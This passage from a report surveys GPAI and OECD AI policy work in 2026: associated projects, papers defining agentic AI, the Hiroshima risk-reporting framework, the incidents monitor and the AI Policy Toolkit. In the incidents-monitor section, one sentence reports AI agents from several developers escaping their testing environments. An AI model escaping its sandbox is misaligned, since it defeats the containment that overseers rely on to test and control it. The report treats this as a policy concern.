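Two new associated projects followed in 2026, one on multilingual AI and one called Living Labs for Impact. The organisers had also listed joint guidance on open-source AI and a comparison of regulatory frameworks as possible next steps. The OECD names neither among the associated projects for 2026, although CEIMIA's own study of interoperability deals with a similar topic to the regulatory comparison.

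The 12 groups' work led to two projects, a reasonable rate for a brainstorming exercise and a better one than Montreal's. None of the five Montreal ideas that reached the work plan became a recognisable project under its own name. It is too early to tell whether the Tokyo projects will produce anything.

### The associated projects of 2026

Scaling Responsible AI Solutions is the most established of the current projects. It gives teams building AI products expert mentors, who help them grow without neglecting privacy, fairness or local law. Five teams completed the first programme in 2023. Each identified its main obstacle to growing responsibly and wrote a plan to overcome it.

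In 2024 CEIMIA added an African branch to the project with Canada's International Development Research Centre. It trained 40 African mentors in four modules totalling ten hours, and about 20 of them now lead the work with the African Centre for Technology Studies. The project opened applications for a third global group of teams in 2025, and activities continue in 2026. CEIMIA reports that the African teams learned to reduce bias and protect sensitive data. There are no published figures on how many teams later expanded or whether the mentors made their products more responsible.

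The Government Data Sharing Roadmap also has a direct predecessor, the 2024 project on government as a provider of data. Its first phase examined case studies in the United Kingdom, Chinese Taipei, Nigeria and Colombia. In the second, the experts wrote a step-by-step guide for public bodies that hold data that AI developers could use. Under the guide, an agency first assesses whether sharing is worthwhile, then chooses a legal and technical mechanism and sets rules for overseeing it. The OECD's *Working Group on Data Governance* lists the guide and its accompanying checklists under November 2024.

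Nigeria's Jigawa State, Türkiye's Digital Transformation Office and Uruguay's digital government agency, AGESIC, piloted the guide. Neither Nigeria nor Uruguay is a GPAI member. CEIMIA reports that the experts used the lessons to improve the guide. The pilots are some of the clearest evidence of use in the portfolio, but they do not show that any of the three bodies has since released more data. CEIMIA planned a web version for late 2025, and the 2026 programme offers workshops to GPAI members.

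VIADUCT (Virtuous Innovative Approaches and Data Use Collaboration for AI Training) covers both privately and publicly held data. It brings together organisations that hold data and developers who want to train AI on it, and looks for lawful arrangements that give both sides a reason to take part. The team plans reports based on real cases, but the OECD does not list any finished ones. VIADUCT has no official predecessor. It most resembles the old intellectual property project, which worked on standard contracts for sharing data and models, and it may have taken over some of that project's unfinished work.

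The AI@Work Labs Network connects research laboratories that study how AI changes jobs. Its 2025 report maps existing research on AI and work and describes what the network could contribute. The network is due to admit new laboratories and begin joint studies in 2026. From 2021, the original GPAI had an AI observatory for the workplace that collected cases from several industries and later included LaborIA, a French centre for research on AI and work. The new network probably builds on the observatory, though the OECD does not describe it as a continuation.

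The student communities project also dates from 2021 and now has a branch at each Centre. CEIMIA runs SimuvAction, Inria runs the AI Grand Challenge, and NICT runs a programme of student field research. Students also hold online discussions and write blogs, reports and policy briefs. This year's Grand Challenge is about higher education in the age of AI. Its organisers will send a final report to the OECD and France's higher education ministry, according to *AI Grand Challenge 2026*, a notice from LIRAES, a Paris research laboratory with a member on the advisory committee. Neither the OECD nor the ministry has promised to act on the students' work.

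Multilingual and Multicultural AI: Empowering Vernacular Voices has the clearer purpose of the two projects that came out of Tokyo. It aims to work with the communities concerned to build datasets and models that reflect more languages and cultures. Nothing in the 2024 work plan resembles it. Datasets would be a more concrete product than most GPAI projects have delivered, but good ones are expensive to make, and the Centres have not published a budget or a list of languages.

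Living Labs for Impact is a planned open online platform where people can collect, test and share good practice in using and governing AI. The original GPAI's group on the future of work published an *AI Living Lab Report* in 2022, but the new project also covers health, education and energy. It risks duplicating other work, since the OECD already runs a catalogue of AI tools and the old innovation group's portal for small firms had a similar purpose. The platform will need to offer something that these do not, perhaps the chance to test a practice before adopting it.

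The Innovation Workshop in Tokyo is probably one of the two associated projects for 2026 that the Centres' page does not name, because the OECD described the event as a GPAI-associated project. The other is still unidentified because the Centres have not published a full list.

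## The core programme on generative AI, governance, data and work

GPAI's core programme consists mainly of policy papers, a scheme through which companies report how they manage AI risks, and several online tools for governments. GPAI named six key projects in the co-chairs' summary of the New Delhi Council in February 2026. By early December, most of them had produced something governments could use, but the agriculture project had produced very little.

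| Priority in February 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A stronger evidence base: wider tracking of public policy, and live data on computing capacity and investment | The Policy Navigator covers 2,297 initiatives; progress on the other data is harder to trace |
| A Hiroshima reporting framework that is easier to use and has more participants | Version 2.0 opened in May, and 35 organisations have published reports since |
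| More analysis of new developments, including agentic AI | A second paper on agentic AI came out in September |
| More resources in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools | A call for open-source tools, and a link to the Hiroshima reports |
| An AI Policy Toolkit for countries inside and outside GPAI | First version released in June |
| Research on agriculture and other priority sectors | A blog post in June; the Toolkit has no sector modules yet |

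The list is not a full work plan, and some of the projects did not start in GPAI. The G7 asked for the Hiroshima framework before the merger, and the OECD's own ministers initiated the Toolkit in 2025. The OECD says its OECD.AI website, which hosts all the online tools, serves both GPAI and OECD governments. GPAI and the OECD also share a Secretariat, so GPAI's work often cannot be clearly separated from the rest of the OECD's work on AI.

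### What counts as agentic AI

*The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (OECD, 2026) attempts to distinguish "AI agent" from "agentic AI", terms that companies use interchangeably. The OECD published the paper a week before the New Delhi meeting and links to it in its PDF of the ministers' summary.

Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto of the Secretariat reviewed definitions in 18 sources and compared them with the OECD's definition of an AI system, according to PPC Land. All 18 mentioned objectives and outputs, and most mentioned autonomy. Only four mentioned the data or other input a system receives.

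They derived two definitions from this. An AI agent perceives and acts on its surroundings with some autonomy, using tools when needed to reach a goal. Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that divide up a task and pursue complex objectives over long periods with little supervision. For example, a program that books a flight would be an agent, while a system in which one agent plans a trip, another compares prices and a third pays would be agentic AI.

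Aranda and Sugimoto also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form goals and reason about them. A thermostat has the first but not the second. They then describe four levels of autonomy:

1. The system makes a recommendation, and only a person can act on it.
2. The system proposes an action and waits for approval.
3. The system acts unless a person stops it.
4. The system acts with no human involvement.

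This scale is probably the most useful part for governments, because a rule can refer to it directly. For example, a regulator could require approval before any system makes a large payment. The distinction between agents and agentic AI is less helpful. The number of agents is a poor guide to the risk, because a single agent can also work for hours on a difficult task with little supervision.

The figures on uptake are weaker than the definitions. One is a 920% rise in GitHub projects using agent frameworks such as AutoGPT between early 2023 and mid-2025. It comes from SuperAGI, a company that makes agent software, and the frameworks were so new in early 2023 that almost any later use would produce a large percentage increase.

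A Stack Overflow survey with more than 49,000 responses is better evidence. About half of the developers used AI agents at work or planned to, and 38% had no plans to. About 81% were concerned about security and privacy, and 87% about accuracy. But the survey defined agents as software that works with "minimal to no direct human intervention", which is narrower than the definition in the OECD paper.

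In its blog summary of the paper, the OECD warns against confusing adoption with maturity. The Secretariat presents the paper as the first step in a longer project and has left accountability, explainability and better international statistics for later.

### What organisations do with agents

The OECD published the second paper, *Agentic AI in organisations*, on 15 September 2026. The Secretariat interviewed organisations in several regions and sectors for it, asking how they develop, use and govern agents. *Agentic AI in organisations* covers human oversight, how agents fit into existing work and how they interact with one another, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026).

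Interviews suit this subject because practice is changing faster than official statistics can track. A practitioner can explain why a company limited an agent's access to its files, or where human approval slowed the work so much that staff stopped using the agent. A survey with fixed questions would probably miss these details. But interviews cannot show how common a practice is, and organisations that agree to discuss their governance are likely to have more of it than average. Interviews also cannot establish whether a safeguard works, because the evidence is the organisation's own account.

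Of the 31 organisations that submitted new Hiroshima reports between June and September 2026, 26 build or deploy agents. Twenty of those 26 described specific ways of identifying the risks, but only eight assessed the whole system, including the agent's tools, its memory and the other systems it can reach. Such an assessment is basic, because a model that can only draft an email poses a much smaller risk than the same model with access to a bank account.

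These organisations also volunteered, so the figures are probably better than they would be across the economy. Even in this group, six organisations with agents reported no specific way to identify the risks of agents.

### How the Hiroshima reporting framework works

The G7's Hiroshima AI Process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in late 2023. Its 11 actions include testing for risks and labelling AI-generated content. In March 2024, G7 ministers committed to monitoring the code's use with the OECD's help. The OECD Secretariat tested a draft questionnaire with 20 organisations from ten countries between July and September 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. It launched the monitoring framework in February 2025. The framework is a G7 project run by the OECD, and GPAI's ministers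 have since made it one of their priorities.

Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI can report if it is based in an OECD or GPAI country, or in another country that adheres to the OECD AI Principles. The questions cover seven themes:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and information security
- public reporting on AI systems
- internal governance and the handling of incidents
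- marking and tracing AI-generated content
- research on safety and on risks to society
- wider human and global interests

The OECD publishes each report in full. Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the Secretariat checks that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but not whether its answers are true. The Secretariat can remove an organisation from the official list for giving inaccurate information or acting contrary to its report, but a journalist, researcher or former employee would probably have to discover the problem first.

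Twenty-five organisations reported in 2025. In the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published that September, the Secretariat analysed the first 20 reports. The other five arrived after publication. The OECD (2025) reported that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. This progress is encouraging but hard to measure, because the first questionnaire allowed very different kinds of answer.

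*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 of the reports for Brookings and collected 110 survey responses from researchers, companies, officials and campaigners. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Several marked questions as not applicable. Bogen and colleagues concluded that this flexibility attracted a wide range of participants but made their reports hard to compare. It was also unclear who the reports were for.

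Version 2.0, launched on 28 May 2026, deals with the first of these problems. Several questions combine tick-boxes with written explanations, so readers can count how many organisations claim a practice and see what each means by it. Model developers, application developers and organisations that only use AI can each focus on the questions relevant to them. The OECD (2026) also simplified the form for small firms and added questions on agents. Bogen and colleagues had also recommended stronger verification, but the new version still relies on organisations to describe themselves honestly.

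### Who reports, and who has stopped

The OECD's list of published reports had 35 entries for 2026 by 30 November. The organisations that reported include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the French public transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in Korea. Meta did not report in either round. Chinese developers appear to be ineligible because China belongs to neither GPAI nor the OECD and has not adhered to the OECD AI Principles.

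A country's role in the G7 process seems to make a large difference to how many reports its organisations submit. Japan, which started the process, supplied nine of the 25 reports in the first round, and France supplied none. The OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris during France's G7 presidency, and French organisations submitted nine of the first 31 reports under that version, the most from any country.

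More than 50 organisations promised in May to use the new version, but only about 20 of them had published a report by the end of November. Amazon, Mistral AI and Capgemini were among those that had not. Some may still publish one, because the OECD has moved the cut-off for its next analysis from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027, according to its *Inside AI risk management* (2026).

Keeping participants is also difficult. Sixteen of the 25 organisations from the first round have reported again. By the end of November, the other nine, including Amazon and SoftBank, had gone more than a year without reporting, which is grounds for removal from the official list. A voluntary scheme has few other sanctions, but if the OECD applied this rule strictly, it would lose some of the best-known names.

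Companies in Europe may find a report fairly easy to prepare. In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (2026), Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter describe CeSIA's comparison of the new questions with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI. They write that 80% of the questions relate to EU requirements, and that 58% of these match strongly or partly. Taken literally, these figures mean that slightly under half of all the questions match strongly or partly. A company can reuse evidence it has already prepared for the EU, but it will still have a good deal to write.

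### The incidents monitor, tools catalogue and Policy Navigator

All three databases began as OECD projects before the merger. The New Delhi list covers the Navigator and the catalogue but not the incidents monitor, which is best treated as OECD work that GPAI can use.

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor creates searchable entries from news reports of harm involving AI and of events that could have led to harm. The OECD intends the monitor to provide evidence for safer AI policy. One entry, from October 2026, covers AI agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that escaped their testing environments. Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé cite this entry in the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (2026) as a reason for governments to prepare for risks whose probability they cannot estimate.

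Because the monitor relies on news reports, it is better at showing what kinds of harm occur than how often they occur. Journalists cover a famous company's chatbot more readily than a faulty benefits system in a small country, and a rise in entries may reflect more coverage rather than more harm.

The Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI lists methods and software that organisations can use to test, document or manage AI systems. GPAI's ministers wanted it to include more open-source tools and to contribute to the Trusted AI Commons, a product of India's AI Impact Summit. Since May, organisations that fill in a Hiroshima report have been able to name the catalogue tools they use and add new ones. This could be more valuable than a longer catalogue, because officials would learn which tools companies choose.

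The Policy Navigator is a database of national AI policies. It contains 2,297 initiatives and 1,091 documents from more than 80 jurisdictions, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*. Governments' contact points submit the entries, which appear online immediately, and check their data twice a year. OECD analysts and the contact points review the entries after they appear, but nobody assesses whether the policies work.

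The Navigator covers many more countries than GPAI's 46 members, but it relies on officials to keep it up to date, and they do not always do so. Its entry on GPAI itself, for example, is outdated.

### The AI Policy Toolkit

The Toolkit, an interactive website, is the most substantial new product on the New Delhi list. It helps officials find gaps in their country's AI policy and see what other governments have done about them. The OECD released it "under" GPAI during its annual ministerial meeting in June 2026, and calls it an "OECD/GPAI initiative" on the tool's page. The website is still labelled a beta version.

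An official starts with a six-part questionnaire on governance; research and investment; energy, connectivity and computing; data governance; adoption; and skills. Each part takes about 15–30 minutes, and different ministries can complete different parts. For each policy, the official chooses between "No/Don't know", "Planned", "In progress" and "Yes/Implemented". Governments at the regional workshops had asked for guidance rather than a test, and the questionnaire produces a list of gaps and priorities without a score or ranking.

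The second part finds examples. A country without an AI training scheme for civil servants, say, can look for schemes elsewhere in its region. The software searches the Policy Navigator, 1,808 OECD publications and 58 blog posts. Three AI models then rate whether each document is relevant to the policy. A document passes if at least two models rate it relevant with high confidence, and the software drops it if none rates it relevant. OECD analysts decide the unclear cases. Users see no more than ten examples worldwide and three from their own region.

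Officials can then ask questions about one document at a time, and the answer appears beside the relevant page. Most of the officials interviewed preferred to see each source in context, even though combining several documents would be more convenient. This is sensible for legal and policy work, where an invented rule could do real damage.

The Secretariat held 14 interviews and four workshops, two in Thailand and one each in Costa Rica and Kenya, before the release. It did not run a full test of the finished product but planned to start one later in 2026. It has also not yet compared the three models' judgements with a fixed set of human ones, so there is no firm figure for how often the models are wrong. The OECD's *AI Policy Toolkit* also notes that the site works only in English and has too few examples from lower-income and non-OECD countries.

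That last gap matters most. Emerging economies valued the questionnaire more than advanced ones did, and officials in all regions found it harder to put a strategy into practice than to write one. Officials in emerging economies need examples from countries with similar budgets and institutions, but the database covers those countries least well. The Secretariat plans short guides on carrying out each policy, which would help. The OECD's *From dialogue to delivery* (2026) reports that officials at the Bangkok workshop in spring 2026 also wanted advice on which actions to take first.

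The Toolkit is also one way for GPAI to reach countries that have not joined. Kenya and Thailand hosted workshops but are not members, and the site's suggestions do not bind them. The hope stated in the launch post is that by June 2027 there will be concrete cases in which the Toolkit has helped a country turn principles into practice. No government has yet publicly credited a policy to it.

### Data, jobs and agriculture

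Ministers put data governance, intellectual property and employment on the Belgrade list of priorities in 2024, but none is a separate priority on the New Delhi list. The Toolkit covers data governance through questions on open data, cross-border transfers and datasets in local languages. The Centres do more practical work on data sharing outside the core programme, through their VIADUCT project and Government Data Sharing Roadmap.

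*Agentic AI in organisations* is the core programme's clearest link to the workplace. The paper has both a GPAI tag and the OECD's keyword "AI and work". The OECD also has a larger programme on AI in work, innovation, productivity and skills, which began with support from Germany's labour ministry several years before the merger. This programme is most likely separate from GPAI, because the OECD lists it on OECD.AI as its own programme and GPAI's ministers did not include it among their priorities. The Centres' AI@Work Labs Network has a firmer connection to GPAI, although it too is outside the core programme.

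Agriculture is on both ministerial lists. The original GPAI also had a farming project, which left no final report. So far the new project's most visible result is a June 2026 blog post by Marten van den Berg and Sara Rendtorff-Smith in the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* collection. Officials from Asia and the Middle East told the Secretariat that good advice on particular sectors, including agriculture, was harder to find than general advice on AI. The Secretariat plans to add sectors to version 2.0 of the Toolkit but has not announced a date.
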